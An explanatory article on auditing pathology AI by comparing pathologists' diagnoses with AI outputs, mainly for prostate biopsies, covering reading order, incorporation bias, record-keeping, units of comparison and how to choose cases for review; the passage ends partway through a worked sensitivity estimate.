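# Periodic audits comparing pathologists' diagnoses with AI outputs

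## How pathologists use AI, and what an audit adds

Pathologists diagnose cancer and other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue under magnification. Some laboratories now scan those slices and analyze the scans with artificial intelligence (AI) software. The software reports where it finds signs of cancer, how aggressive the cancer looks, or what share of the cells carry a certain stain. In a periodic audit, the laboratory compares the pathologists' diagnoses with the AI outputs for a batch of finished cases and investigates the cases where they differ. It repeats the audit every few months because the software, the slides and the people can all change.

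Prostate biopsies are the best worked example because so many AI products exist for them. In *Establishing an open register of AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews and Treanor (2026) count twelve prostate products with EU or UK approval for routinely stained slides, as many as for breast and more than for any other specialty.

### One biopsy, from needle to report

A urologist takes needle cores from the prostate, either through the rectum or through the skin behind the scrotum. Laboratory staff fix the cores in formalin, set them in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the pink and purple dyes used routinely in pathology. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed 1,049 AI-assisted cases at three English hospitals. The cases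 produced at least 8,500 slides, or about eight per case.

A scanner photographs each slide in tiles and stitches them into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that both the pathologist and the AI can read. At 40× magnification, one image takes up 1 to 3 gigabytes, according to Li (2026) in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*. A barcode links the image to the patient's entry in the laboratory information system, the database that holds cases and reports.

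The next steps vary between laboratories. Deman, Broeckx and colleagues (2025), in *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory*, describe the process at their hospital group in Antwerp. The information system labels the slides that need AI analysis and specifies which product to run, and a separate server sends them to the vendor's cloud. The laboratory receives a heat map, which colours the suspicious regions of the slide, and a partly pre-filled report. The pathologist reviews both, makes any corrections and validates the report, which then goes into the patient's electronic record.

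For a prostate biopsy, the pathologist has to decide whether cancer is present and, if so, how aggressive it is. Pathologists measure aggressiveness with the Gleason score, which adds together two numbers for how far the glands have lost their normal structure. They then convert the score into a Grade Group, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5. A difference of one Grade Group can change a patient's treatment. In the English study, doctors offered one man active surveillance (regular monitoring in place of surgery or radiotherapy) at Grade Group 2, and would not have offered it at Grade Group 3.

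Some prostate biopsies can't be clearly classified as benign or malignant. Pathologists use the label atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) when a few glands look suspicious but provide too little evidence to diagnose cancer. A pathologist in doubt can order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins. A common combination for prostate tissue stains p63, a protein in the basal cells that surround benign glands but are absent in cancer, and AMACR, which cancer cells tend to overproduce.

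In one case described by Browning and colleagues, the pathologist did a staged read, recording a diagnosis before opening the AI output. The pathologist noticed a tiny focus, thought it was probably benign, and recorded a benign diagnosis. The AI, Paige Prostate, marked the same focus as suspicious. Immunohistochemistry followed, the final report gave Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on to active surveillance. The pathologist had already been considering immunohistochemistry and had expected the AI output to support the request. Knowing that a second read was coming had shifted the threshold for the first. A count of disagreements would still record this as a cancer that the AI caught and the pathologist missed. The case is a single anecdote, as Browning and colleagues acknowledge, but it is worth remembering when interpreting such counts.

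### What the AI does, and what a pathologist can check by eye

Marking suspicious areas is the easiest AI task to check, because the pathologist can look at the area highlighted on the heat map and see whether the glands there have the features of cancer.

Pathologists can also check an AI's grade by looking at the slide, but this check is less reliable because pathologists looking at the same glands often disagree about the grade. Scoring a stain is closer to counting because it measures what fraction of the tumour cells are brown. A pathologist can estimate this fraction at a glance and recount a small field if the AI's number looks odd.

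Other software sorts the queue so that pathologists see likely cancers first. A pathologist still reads every case and so eventually finds out whether the sorting was right. A sorting mistake delays the diagnosis, and that delay isn't visible on the slide.

A laboratory can also withhold the AI's result until the pathologist has finished the case, or even signed it out, and use it only to catch errors. *Digitization of Pathology Labs* (Schwen, Kiehl and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the software shows its result only if it differs substantially from the pathologist's assessment.

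Pathologists cannot check some AI outputs by looking at the slide. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a review, describes algorithms that infer gene mutations in colon cancer from ordinary H&E slides. The College of American Pathologists (2025), the professional body that also accredits laboratories, discusses this problem in a letter to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If an AI system reports that a prostate cancer probably carries a specific mutation, the pathologist cannot confirm or refute it from the slide, and the laboratory has to pay for a molecular test. A predicted prognosis is even harder to check, because the only test is what later happens to the patient. For these products, an audit has to compare the AI output with the molecular result or the patient's outcome, because the pathologist never made a judgement that matches it.

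Most products on the market produce output that can be compared with a pathologist's diagnosis. Of the 33 H&E products that Matthews and Treanor examined, 20 perform some mix of detecting, grading and measuring cancer, while four predict prognosis or response to treatment.

The College of American Pathologists' *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for a congressional hearing, explains that vendors design commercial tools to err on the side of caution and flag anything that might be relevant. A laboratory that compares diagnoses with AI outputs should therefore expect many cases in which the pathologist rightly dismissed the AI's flag. If a pathologist stops dismissing such flags, it can lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

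### How many laboratories use it

Fewer pathologists use AI than the volume of published research might suggest. AI of this kind needs scanned slides, and most American practices don't have them. The College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026) reports that 26% of 378 practice leaders surveyed in 2025 said they digitise slides. Just over half of those, or 15% of all practices surveyed, use the scans for primary diagnosis. The share that also runs AI on them must be smaller still. In its letter to the FDA, the College described relatively few models in a limited number of laboratories, and said it was too early to name generally applicable best practices for monitoring them.

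Regulatory approvals are also limited, at least in the United States. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (Matzko, Kucukgoz and colleagues, 2026) found only four FDA-authorised AI products that analyse whole-slide images for cancer, one of them for loose cells rather than tissue. As of December 2024, radiology accounted for 76% of FDA-approved AI devices and pathology for under 0.5%, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*. *STEP* (2026), a paper on trialling pathology AI inside the routine workflow, describes clinical uptake as limited even for the cleared products.

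Europe has far more products to choose from. The British register lists 90 with EU or UK approval, including those for stains other than H&E. Scanning is also growing. *Digital Technology Is Ready. Are We?* (Allerton, 2026) reports that the National Pathology Imaging Co-operative, the programme behind the register, now connects 18 sites and scans about 150,000 slides a month. That figure doesn't show how many slides go through an AI product. In March, the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) was still asking its members for up-to-date information on digital pathology and AI in their services.

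In *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*, a survey in Jordan, about 70% of respondents had a slide scanner, but only 10% used digital pathology in routine diagnosis. A laboratory that audits its AI today is therefore an early adopter of a new product, and has few other laboratories to compare experiences with.

### What makes it an audit

In a clinical audit, a department sets a standard in advance, measures its practice against that standard, changes something where practice falls short, and then measures again. For AI, the standard might be a maximum share of discordant cases, which are those the pathologist and the AI place in different predefined categories, such as benign and cancer. The department needs the standard to judge whether its practice falls short, and the second measurement to check whether the change worked.

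Laboratories already run several other checks, and it is easy to assume that one of them covers the same ground.

| Check | When | Material | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before first use on patients | Past cases with settled diagnoses | Does the tool work on our slides? |
| Quality control | Every day of use | Control samples, scanner checks | Is the system working today? |
| Proficiency testing | About twice a year | Identical specimens sent to many laboratories | Do we get the right answer on a shared test? |
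| Incident reporting | When someone notices a problem | The case that went wrong | What happened here, and could it happen again? |
| Clinical audit | At set intervals | A planned sample of the laboratory's own finished cases | Does our everyday practice still meet the standard? |

The daily and twice-yearly intervals come from American practice for conventional laboratory tests, and the College of American Pathologists considers them suitable for AI too. It also points out a weakness in applying proficiency testing to AI unchanged. A chemistry analyser should give the same reading on the same sample anywhere, but an AI product depends on the statistical details of local images. A good score on slides from elsewhere may therefore be a poor guide to its performance locally, and the shared test may never detect a gradual local change.

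Incident reporting has a different gap because it depends on somebody noticing the error. If the AI and the pathologist both miss a small cancer, no one files a report. The patient may come back two years later with a larger tumour, and even then the miss is found only if someone thinks to pull the old slide.

People rely on validation more than any other check, but it can involve surprisingly few cases. Deman and colleagues validated their prostate tool on 20 past cases and found 100% agreement with the earlier diagnoses and with outside pathologists affiliated with the vendor. A tool that got one case in ten wrong would still get a perfect score on 20 randomly chosen cases about 12% of the time. The Antwerp team argues that validation continues with each case, because the heat map sits on top of an unaltered image and the pathologist in effect assesses every slide both with and without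 it. This limits the risk to any one patient, but it validates the tool only if someone records both assessments and counts how often they differ, as an audit does.

Wider testing by the manufacturer would help, but laboratories can't assume that it has happened. Staining recipes, tissue preparation and scanners differ between sites, and any of these differences can cause errors in a model that wasn't trained on similar images. Only four of the 33 H&E products in Matthews and Treanor's analysis had any reported testing on British data, and about half had no publication describing their development and testing. A silent trial, in which the AI runs on live cases and nobody acts on the output, is a more demanding test, but *STEP* calls its use in pathology exceptionally limited. Even a thorough trial's results can become out of date after a new scanner, a software update or a change in the mix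 of patients.

### Two readers, and no answer key

Comparing the pathologist's diagnoses with the AI's outputs can reveal mistakes by either one, such as cancers that the pathologist overlooked and the AI marked, or false alarms that the pathologist dismissed. This is much of an audit's appeal, because most laboratories can't afford to have a second pathologist re-read every biopsy, and the AI has already analyzed them.

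But a discordance, taken alone, does not tell anyone which reader was wrong, and a match does not show that either was right. Agreement is not accuracy. In the part of the English study that used staged reads, 19 patients received a different Grade Group after the pathologist had looked at the AI output and, where needed, sought a second opinion. The case list that Browning and colleagues publish allows a count of who turned out to be closer. In nine of the 19 the final grade matched the AI's. In the other ten it matched neither the AI's grade nor the pathologist's original one. And in one of those ten the pathologist and the AI had both said Grade Group 4, a second opinion said 3, and the final report said 3. A simple comparison would have filed that case under agreement and moved on. (Grading being what it is, a fourth opinion might have said 4 again.)

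An audit therefore needs a reference diagnosis, meaning the diagnosis it treats as correct, and the source of that diagnosis matters as much as the comparison. Browning and colleagues measured the AI's standalone accuracy against the final signed report, which pathologists had reached with the AI output available to them. They state this openly, and it is hard to avoid in a working hospital. But if the AI output made pathologists more likely to agree with it, the score will tend to overstate the AI's accuracy.

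Greater agreement among pathologists who use AI doesn't necessarily mean that their diagnoses are more accurate. The College of American Pathologists cites research on prostate grading in which AI assistance significantly increased agreement among pathologists, and it counts this in the technology's favour. It may be right to do so, since pathologists who differ over a grade can't all be correct. But agreement also rises when everyone defers to the same AI output, including in cases where that output is wrong. Distinguishing better diagnosis from shared deference requires a reference diagnosis reached independently of the AI.

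## What the audit must record, and who reads first

A laboratory can check its AI against an independent diagnosis only if the pathologist wrote one down before seeing the AI output. Laboratory information systems are designed to store signed reports, and an auditor can't tell from a signed report alone what the pathologist first thought, what the AI marked, or which version of the software was running. The laboratory has to decide to keep these records before the audit starts, because they are very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

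### The fields

Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a prostate AI product on 150 slides from Indian hospitals and proposed what a laboratory using it should record. They list the model version, the scanner and stain, the image's quality-control status, the AI output, the final diagnosis, any discordance, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI output, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. They also want the pathologist to record an independent diagnosis before seeing the AI output. Several of them work for the product's maker, Qritive, and they acknowledge that the scheme still needs testing in practice. The list is nonetheless sensible, and the table adds the alert threshold, when the pathologist opened the AI output, and later changes to the report.

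| Field | What an auditor can work out from it |
|---|---|
| AI version and threshold | Whether a jump in disagreements began with a software change |
| Scanner, stain, image quality | Whether the AI erred on a good slide or a bad one |
| Raw AI output | What the AI would have flagged at another threshold |
| Pathologist's first diagnosis | What the pathologist thought without the AI |
| Whether and when the pathologist opened the AI output | Whether the AI could have influenced the diagnosis |
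| Final diagnosis | Whether the pathologist moved, and in which direction |
| Reason for accepting or rejecting the AI | Whether the same error keeps coming back |
| Extra stains ordered | Which diagnoses have firmer support, and how much work false alarms cause |
| Later revisions | Errors that both readers made |

Saraf and colleagues say a laboratory should revalidate the tool after any material change in tissue processing, staining, scanner, image compression, model version or confidence threshold, or in the rule that combines many small findings into one result for the slide. Some of these changes happen inside the software, where a pathologist might not notice them. The audit needs to record when each change happened, so that if disagreements double in April, the auditor can see what else changed that month.

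The threshold is the score above which the AI flags something, and it can affect the count more than anything the pathologist does. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Utrecht of software that marks possible cancer in lymph nodes with yellow, orange or red outlines, in rising order of suspicion. The average slide had 7.1 yellow outlines, 1.7 orange and 1.7 red, so an audit that counts every outline as a flag would find about six times as many flags as one that counts only the red. A laboratory that keeps the raw output can recount later under a different rule.

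The audit must record image quality because many AI errors start with how the slide was prepared. In the Indian test, the AI called three of the 41 benign slides malignant. Folded tissue explained two of these errors, and a staining artefact explained the third. Better slide preparation might have prevented all three, but an auditor who saw only the diagnoses would blame the software.

The audit should record when the pathologist opened the AI output, which is easy to forget. In Utrecht, pathologists could consult the AI as much or as little as they liked, so an "AI-assisted" case might be one in which nobody looked at the output. A time stamp rules that out, but it doesn't prove that the pathologist looked in the right place. One Utrecht pathologist had the AI output available and still overlooked a small metastasis that the software had outlined in yellow and orange.

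Pathologists are more likely to fill in the reason field if it has a short menu (artefact, inflammation, benign mimic, borderline grade) with room for a comment than if it is an empty box. They should complete it at the time, since few will remember months later why they dismissed a flag.

The audit should record extra stains because the AI output affects which cases get them. Immunohistochemistry often gives the firmest answer available, but pathologists order it only for some cases. They may stain a tiny focus because the AI flagged it, but they won't stain one that neither they nor the AI noticed. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains that accuracy figures become biased when the use of a model affects which cases receive a confirmed answer. The paper also tests a correction that gives more weight to confirmed cases that resemble many unconfirmed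 ones. If a laboratory stained one in five cases of a certain kind, each stained case would count five times. The correction fails if pathologists ordered stains because of something on the slide that nobody wrote down.

Later revisions are one of the few ways to learn about errors that both readers made. A second look before the cancer team's meeting can overturn a signed diagnosis, and so can the examination of a prostate that a surgeon later removes. The laboratory should keep the original diagnosis next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change.

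### Who reads first

In a concurrent read, the pathologist sees the AI output while making the diagnosis. In an unassisted read, the laboratory withholds the output throughout, although it can run the AI in the background and compare its output with the diagnosis later. In a staged read, the pathologist commits to a diagnosis, then opens the AI output and may revise the diagnosis.

Concurrent reading is convenient for daily work but bad for an audit that keeps only the final report. Suppose a laboratory reports 1,000 biopsies, and its pathologists, working alone, would agree with the AI on 900 of them, or 90%. Both are right on those 900. On the other 100, the AI is wrong 60 times and the pathologist 40 times.

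Now the pathologists see the AI output as they read, and in 50 of the 100 disputed cases they change their diagnosis to match it. The change corrects the diagnosis in 30 of those cases, where the AI was right, and introduces an error in the other 20, where it was wrong. Agreement rises to 95%, although the AI is no more accurate than before. In the final reports, all 50 cases look like ordinary agreement, so nobody can tell the corrections from the new errors. If the pathologists had changed their diagnosis in 80 cases, agreement would have reached 98%, even though the AI is right only 94% of the time.

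This is incorporation bias, which arises when a test's result helps determine the answer used to judge it. A related problem affects predictive software. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Once clinicians trust the model, they follow up more closely with the patients it scores as high-risk, which biases the usual accuracy measures. The model tends to look worse than it is, because when follow-up keeps a patient out of hospital, the warning seems mistaken. By contrast, pathology software tends to look better than it is, because the pathologist's trust in it changes the diagnosis but not the disease.

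A staged read avoids most of this. The laboratory records each pathologist's diagnosis before and after they see the AI output. Once it has established the correct diagnosis, it can count how often the AI moved the pathologist towards it and how often away from it. The laboratory must lock the first diagnosis before showing the AI output, or the pathologist will be tempted to revise it. In the English study, pathologists locked their diagnoses only after getting any stains or second opinions they wanted, so the comparison was with a complete unaided workup.

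The tiny focus in the English study showed that knowing the AI output is coming can still alter the first diagnosis. Browning and colleagues also suspect that some of their pathologists looked harder during the staged phase, "over-thinking the case" to avoid being shown wrong by the AI output. At one hospital, pathologists gave the in-between label ASAP to 6.0% of cases before the AI was introduced, 9.2% during staged reads and 3.9% during concurrent reads, though Browning and colleagues add that the differences could be random. A pathologist who knows the AI output is coming could also take less care.

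Unassisted reads come closest to showing how pathologists perform alone, but they don't show how pathologists perform with the AI, which is how patients are diagnosed every day. An audit meant to measure both the software and its users needs some cases read without the AI and some read with it.

### What each order costs

Concurrent reading is usually the quickest. In *AI for pathologists*, a study of lymph-node slides, mean reading time fell from 54.7 seconds per slide without AI to 42.1 seconds with it. A researcher in Utrecht, timing with a stopwatch, found a larger saving, from about six minutes per specimen to under four. However, there were only 27 timings, and 23 were of the same pathologist.

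The studies comparing staged and concurrent reading come from radiology. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans, found that concurrent reading shortened reporting time and staged reading lengthened it. In the two studies that directly compared them, staged reading found about two percentage points more of the nodules. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, also describes concurrent reading as faster, with minimally poorer performance. Staged reading, which is better for auditing, may therefore also be slightly better for patients. It is uncertain whether this holds for tissue slides, because finding nodules in a stack of CT images is quite different from grading glands.

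Filling in the form adds to the reading time. One of the three English hospitals gave up on staged reading after 11 cases because the detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long. A form for permanent use has to be much shorter than a research form. If entering a first diagnosis takes two minutes, a hospital with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year would spend about 33 hours a year on it. Entering it for only one case in ten would take a little over three hours.

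### Withholding the AI from some cases

A laboratory can therefore keep concurrent reading as its routine and withhold the AI output from a sample of cases. The software can hide the output for a random selection, say one case in ten. Or the laboratory can alternate periods with and without AI, as van Dooijeweert and colleagues did, switching every two weeks. Their pathologists thought switching from case to case would be impractical in a busy laboratory, and the two-week schedule matched the staff rota, so the same people worked in both arms of the study.

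The weakness of alternating periods is that the cases may differ between them. In the Utrecht trial, 75% of specimens in the AI periods were free of cancer, against 62% in the periods without AI, though the team had thought such a difference highly unlikely over so short a trial. A faulty batch of stain or a scanner repair could also distort the comparison if it fell in only one period. Random selection spreads these differences across both groups. It is also less work for pathologists if the software hides the AI output, because they then have nothing to switch.

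Small samples give imprecise estimates of the discordance rate. A hospital that does 1,000 biopsies a year and audits one in ten will review 100 cases. If ten of those are discordant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Saraf and colleagues suggest testing a milder approach that shows the pathologist where the AI flags cancer but delays its grade. The pathologist would keep the AI's help with detection and still grade every cancer independently. This looks attractive for prostate biopsies, where disagreements are more often about grade and a missed flag does the most harm in detection.

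The most careful discussion of the ethics of withholding a tool that might help the patient concerns scores that predict a patient's risk of illness. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, consider leaving some patients without a score so that the model's owners can retrain it on cases it hasn't influenced. A doctor should want a useful score for every patient, but if every patient gets it, the data for the next version become contaminated and later patients get worse scores. Chislett and colleagues don't think this conflict has a general answer. They find withholding easier to defend for a Scottish score that predicts emergency admission over the coming year, where the harm is likely to be small and slow. For an alarm that checks hospital patients for sepsis every 15 minutes, they consider withholding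 a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

Asking for volunteers doesn't solve the problem either. Volunteers differ from other patients, which biases the sample, and consent doesn't excuse exposing someone to serious harm. Random selection without consent gives better data, but Chislett and colleagues warn that it could damage trust in the health service. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) concedes that the practice "appears ethically tenuous" and defends it mainly because there is often no good alternative. Where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the paper accepts a less accurate model for everyone.

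Withholding AI output is easier in pathology than in predicting hospital admissions, where an audit needs a year of follow-up unaffected by the model's predictions. A pathology audit needs only the pathologist's opinion. For a randomly chosen sample of cases, the laboratory can reveal the AI output once that opinion is recorded, resolve any difference and then send out the report, so the patient loses only a little time. The English hospitals ran their staged reads as an evaluation of an existing service and didn't need individual consent or outside ethical review, although the rules may differ in other countries.

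Withholding the AI's output until after the report is issued is harder to justify once a laboratory believes that the AI catches cancers, but easier when another check protects the patient. In Utrecht, every specimen that looked free of cancer on the H&E slides was tested with immunohistochemistry, whether or not the pathologist had used the AI.

### Turning a heat map into a diagnosis

An AI produces numbers and coloured regions, while a pathologist writes a diagnosis in words, so the laboratory has to sort both into the same categories before it can count disagreements.

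The product that Saraf and colleagues tested does part of this itself. It cuts the image into tiles, outlines each region it recognises and labels it as benign tissue, one of three cancer patterns, or something else such as inflammation. It also gives each region a confidence score and measures its area. A second program uses these to classify the whole slide as benign or malignant. An update to the second program could change a slide's classification while every outline stayed the same, which is another reason to store both the outlines and the classification. Paige Prostate, the product in the English study, labels each slide suspicious or not suspicious and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot.

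The pathologist's diagnoses also need sorting into categories, which is difficult for those between benign and malignant, such as ASAP. Browning and colleagues counted ASAP as cancer. By that rule, the AI missed 11 cases during the staged phase, but nine were ASAP, which Paige Prostate is not trained to recognise separately. If ASAP counted as benign, the misses would fall to two, and some correct flags would become false alarms. Saraf and colleagues' product would behave differently, because its developers labelled ASAP as low-grade cancer during training so that it would flag anything doubtful. The same ASAP diagnosis could count as agreement with one product and disagreement with the other, so a laboratory has to define its categories for the product it uses.

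Grades need similar rules. The English study compared each reader's highest grade in a case and ignored differences between Grade Groups 4 and 5, because these seldom affect the immediate choice of treatment. That decision removed 18 of the 386 staged cases from the list for adjudication. It is reasonable, but if a laboratory changes its rule halfway through the year, its discordance rate will change for no medical reason.

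### Cores, slides and cases

The same results can look excellent or poor depending on the unit of comparison. Suppose two patients each have 12 needle cores, and the pathologist is right about both.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist | All 12 cores benign | Cancer in 5 cores |
| AI | Flags 1 core | Flags 1 of those 5 cores |
| Agreement by core | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Agreement by case | No | Yes |

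One false alarm makes Patient A's whole case discordant. Patient B's case still counts as agreement, even though the AI missed four of the five cancerous cores, because the overall result was "cancer" for both the pathologist and the AI.

A low false-alarm rate per slide can become a high rate per case, because one false alarm on any slide can spoil the whole case. In the Indian test, three of 41 benign slides, or about 7%, had false alarms. If each core had its own slide and errors struck at random, 60% of entirely benign 12-core cases would contain at least one false alarm. Errors tend to cluster, since one badly stained batch can affect a patient's whole set, so the real figure would probably be lower than 60%, though still far above 7%.

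Comparing by case has a clear advantage because doctors treat the patient rather than individual cores. Browning and colleagues chose it for that reason, but noted that it is lenient on missed cancer and strict on false alarms. Missed cores can also matter, because pathologists report how much cancer there is and on which side, and the core the AI missed may hold the most aggressive part of the tumour.

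The English rules also had a gap here. If a case was already clearly malignant, the pathologist could disregard an AI flag on another core, and the grading comparison ignored any area the pathologist had called benign. Suppose a pathologist found a Grade Group 1 cancer in one core and overlooked a Grade Group 4 cancer in another. Even if the AI flagged the second core, neither rule would have required anyone to investigate, although the pathologist could ask for a second opinion.

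An audit works best when it records results at the smallest unit that both the pathologist and the AI assess, often the slide, and also reports agreement by case. Some laboratories put several cores on one slide. If a product gives only one verdict per slide, the audit can't show which core the verdict refers to unless the laboratory also keeps the location.

### Getting the data out, and keeping it

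The pathologist's diagnosis is often written in prose, which makes it hard to extract. A search for "carcinoma" will also find "no evidence of carcinoma", and simple rules can misclassify a phrase such as "suspicious for but not diagnostic of malignancy". Extraction errors look just like disagreements between the pathologist and the AI. If a script misreads 20 reports in 1,000, it can add 20 false discordances to 50 real ones. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the extracted diagnoses by hand, including cases the script recorded as agreement, because a misreading can also hide a real discordance.

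Structured reports, in which the pathologist picks the diagnosis and grade from fixed options, avoid most of this. The Utrecht trial took its data from structured reports and the image archive. Where the AI fills in part of the report in advance, as it does in Antwerp, the laboratory should save the draft too. If the system keeps only the pathologist's corrected text, the audit will miss the disagreement.

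Even well-funded researchers can find that hospitals never stored the data they need. Browning and colleagues built a separate data-capture system but could analyse second opinions at only one of three sites. Another site didn't routinely record them, and at the third, a second pathologist reported every case. The researchers also didn't log technical failures systematically. Auditors should log these failures, because if the AI tends to fail on poor slides, excluding those cases will make it look better than it is.

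Some of the most useful data may sit on the vendor's servers, including the software version, the settings and when someone opened the result. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a safety framework for radiology AI, recommends linking every run to a model version and storing the output with the clinician's eventual diagnosis and any dissent. It proposes one platform for all of a hospital's AI products, because building one for each would cost too much. The same arrangement would suit pathology, and it would keep the vendor under audit from holding the only copy of the evidence.

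How long to keep everything depends on how long an error can go unnoticed, and a missed prostate cancer may go unnoticed for years. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories to keep histopathology slides and pathology reports for at least ten years, and tissue blocks for at least two. It makes sense to keep the AI output and the software's version number as long as the slide, because a laboratory can rescan an old slide but may no longer be able to run the old software, particularly if the vendor has replaced it in the cloud. Before signing a contract, the laboratory should check that it specifies what the laboratory can export, in what format, how much notice it will get of a new version, and what happens to the logs if it changes supplier.

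## Which cases to review, and how disagreements are settled

Once both diagnoses are on record, the laboratory has to choose which cases to review. Pathologists reviewed one another's work long before AI, and they do it for two reasons. They want to catch errors before patients are harmed, so they review cases where errors are likely. They also want to know how often errors happen, which requires reviewing some cases where nobody suspects one.

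### How pathologists already check one another

Random review is the simplest method. *Improving quality control in the routine practice for histopathological interpretation* (Ko, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a large Korean laboratory where pathologists do blinded re-reads of about 12 randomly chosen stomach and bowel biopsies per colleague each month. In 33 months they found 18 discordances in 5,789 slides, or about one in 320. None was severe or led to a revised diagnosis. The reviewers mostly found errors a month or two after the report, often too late to help the patient.

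Targeted review concentrates on cases where errors are more likely or more harmful. Cancer centres, for example, may re-read the slides of patients referred from elsewhere. *Pathology re-review as an essential component of breast cancer management* (Kleer, 2010) discusses a study from Halifax, Nova Scotia, in which re-reading 93 breast cancer cases changed the diagnosis in ten (11%) by enough to matter for treatment. That is about 35 times the Korean rate, but discordance rates depend heavily on how the reviewers picked the cases. The Halifax cases were all cancers, each with a grade and other details to get wrong, while many of the Korean biopsies were presumably benign, so the difference doesn't mean the Korean pathologists were better.

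Some British departments also hold discrepancy meetings, where pathologists review diagnoses that turned out to be wrong or disputed. Like incident reports, these meetings cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. *An Analysis of Diagnostic Discrepancies in the Pathology Departments* used the minutes of these meetings to study errors in Wigan and Salford over two years.

The United States has a stricter rule for cervical smears, where staff search for a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a second qualified person to re-read at least 10% of the cases that the first screener called negative. The laboratory must choose these cases at random, include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and finish the second reading before reporting the results. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice*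 (2021) applies the 10% to each screener separately, so that everyone's work is checked.

When a patient is found to have a severe abnormality or cancer, the federal rule also requires the laboratory to review any negative smears it still holds from her previous five years. A laboratory using prostate AI could do the same with the earlier benign biopsies of men found to have cancer. The reviewer should see those slides mixed with slides from men who stayed well, because anyone who knows that a cancer appeared later will find the old slide more suspicious.

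The federal standard for tissue biopsies, unlike the one for smears, sets no quota for re-reading. A laboratory that wants to re-read biopsies that both the pathologist and the AI called benign has to decide how many.

### The 2026 guideline on diagnostic error

The main professional guidance on case review is the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), which updates a guideline from 2016. It strongly recommends that pathologists have procedures for reviewing cases and that they review them in time to benefit the patient. It also advises them to document the procedures, monitor the results periodically, act when agreement is poor, and use published grading scales, often with fewer levels, when they can't agree on grades.

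A review counts as timely if the reviewer finishes it, and the laboratory makes any necessary correction, before treatment begins. Ideally it happens before the report goes out, partly because American patients now often see their results before their doctor does. A wrong diagnosis in the electronic record also gets copied into other notes, and the correction may go to a surgeon who has already handed the patient over to someone else. The College also wants the reviewer to be independent, at least as expert as the first pathologist, and working in a department where people can safely admit mistakes.

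Many studies support this, but the evidence is not very strong. In the guideline's methods supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list 52 studies in support of the first recommendation. Forty used existing records, and the only meta-analysis scored 2 out of 11 on a quality checklist. The College rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate. The panel asked whether targeted review finds more errors than random review, and whether AI helps, but it does not recommend a particular way of choosing cases in any of its six statements.

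Under the College of American Pathologists' 2016 guideline and the 2024 draft of its update, pathologists were to monitor the results of case review continuously. The final version uses "periodically" instead, so a laboratory can follow the guideline with a quarterly audit, as long as patients' cases don't wait until the end of the quarter. It can resolve discordances before the reports go out, re-read a random sample within days, and save the statistics for the audit meeting.

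### Using the AI to choose the cases

Ko and colleagues built a system that uses AI to choose which cases to review. The pathologist diagnoses the biopsy under the microscope and signs the report. Staff then scan the slide, and the AI sorts it into one of three classes: malignant, precancerous (dysplasia) or neither. A program uses keywords to sort the pathologist's diagnosis into the same classes and lists the cases where the two differ, usually by the next day. Because the AI runs only after the pathologist signs the report, its output can't influence the first diagnosis.

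The team tuned the system to catch missed disease. If the AI put slides from the same piece of tissue into different classes, the system kept the most serious class. This created discordances that a majority rule would have avoided, but the team accepted the extra work.

In a three-month trial with four pathologists, the AI checked 26,080 slides and the pathologists reviewed 814 of them. Ko and colleagues report that this review found 17 to 30 times as many potential errors as the monthly random review had, after an average of 1.2 days. Many of these flags will turn out not to be errors, since the system is designed to flag anything serious. But random review had taken thousands of re-reads and changed no diagnoses, so a busy laboratory has reason to prefer the AI's list.

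The drawback is that more than 25,000 slides got no second look from a pathologist. If the pathologist and the AI both missed a cancer on one of those slides, the system could not find it.

### What the discordant cases leave out

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 prostate biopsies, each with a pathologist's diagnosis recorded before the AI output was visible. Reviewers settle all 60 cases where the pathologist and the AI disagree, and do not review the other 940.

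| Result | Cases | Truly cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 380 | 380 (assumed) |
| AI alone positive | 40 | 8 |
| Pathologist alone positive | 20 | 18 |
| Both negative | 560 | Nobody has checked |

The laboratory now knows of 406 cancers: 380 that both the pathologists and the AI found, 8 that only the AI found and 18 that only the pathologists found. The pathologists found 398 of the 406, so their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, appears to be 98.0%. The AI found 388, or 95.6%.

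Both figures assume that all 560 double negatives are benign. Suppose a reviewer re-reads a random 56 of them, one in ten, and finds one cancer. Each re-read case represents ten, so the best estimate is ten missed cancers among the 560. The estimated total number of cancers rises to 416, and the pathologists' sensitivity falls to 398 out of 416, or 95.7%. Their missed cancers rise from eight to about 18, most of them in cases where the pathologist and the AI agreed.

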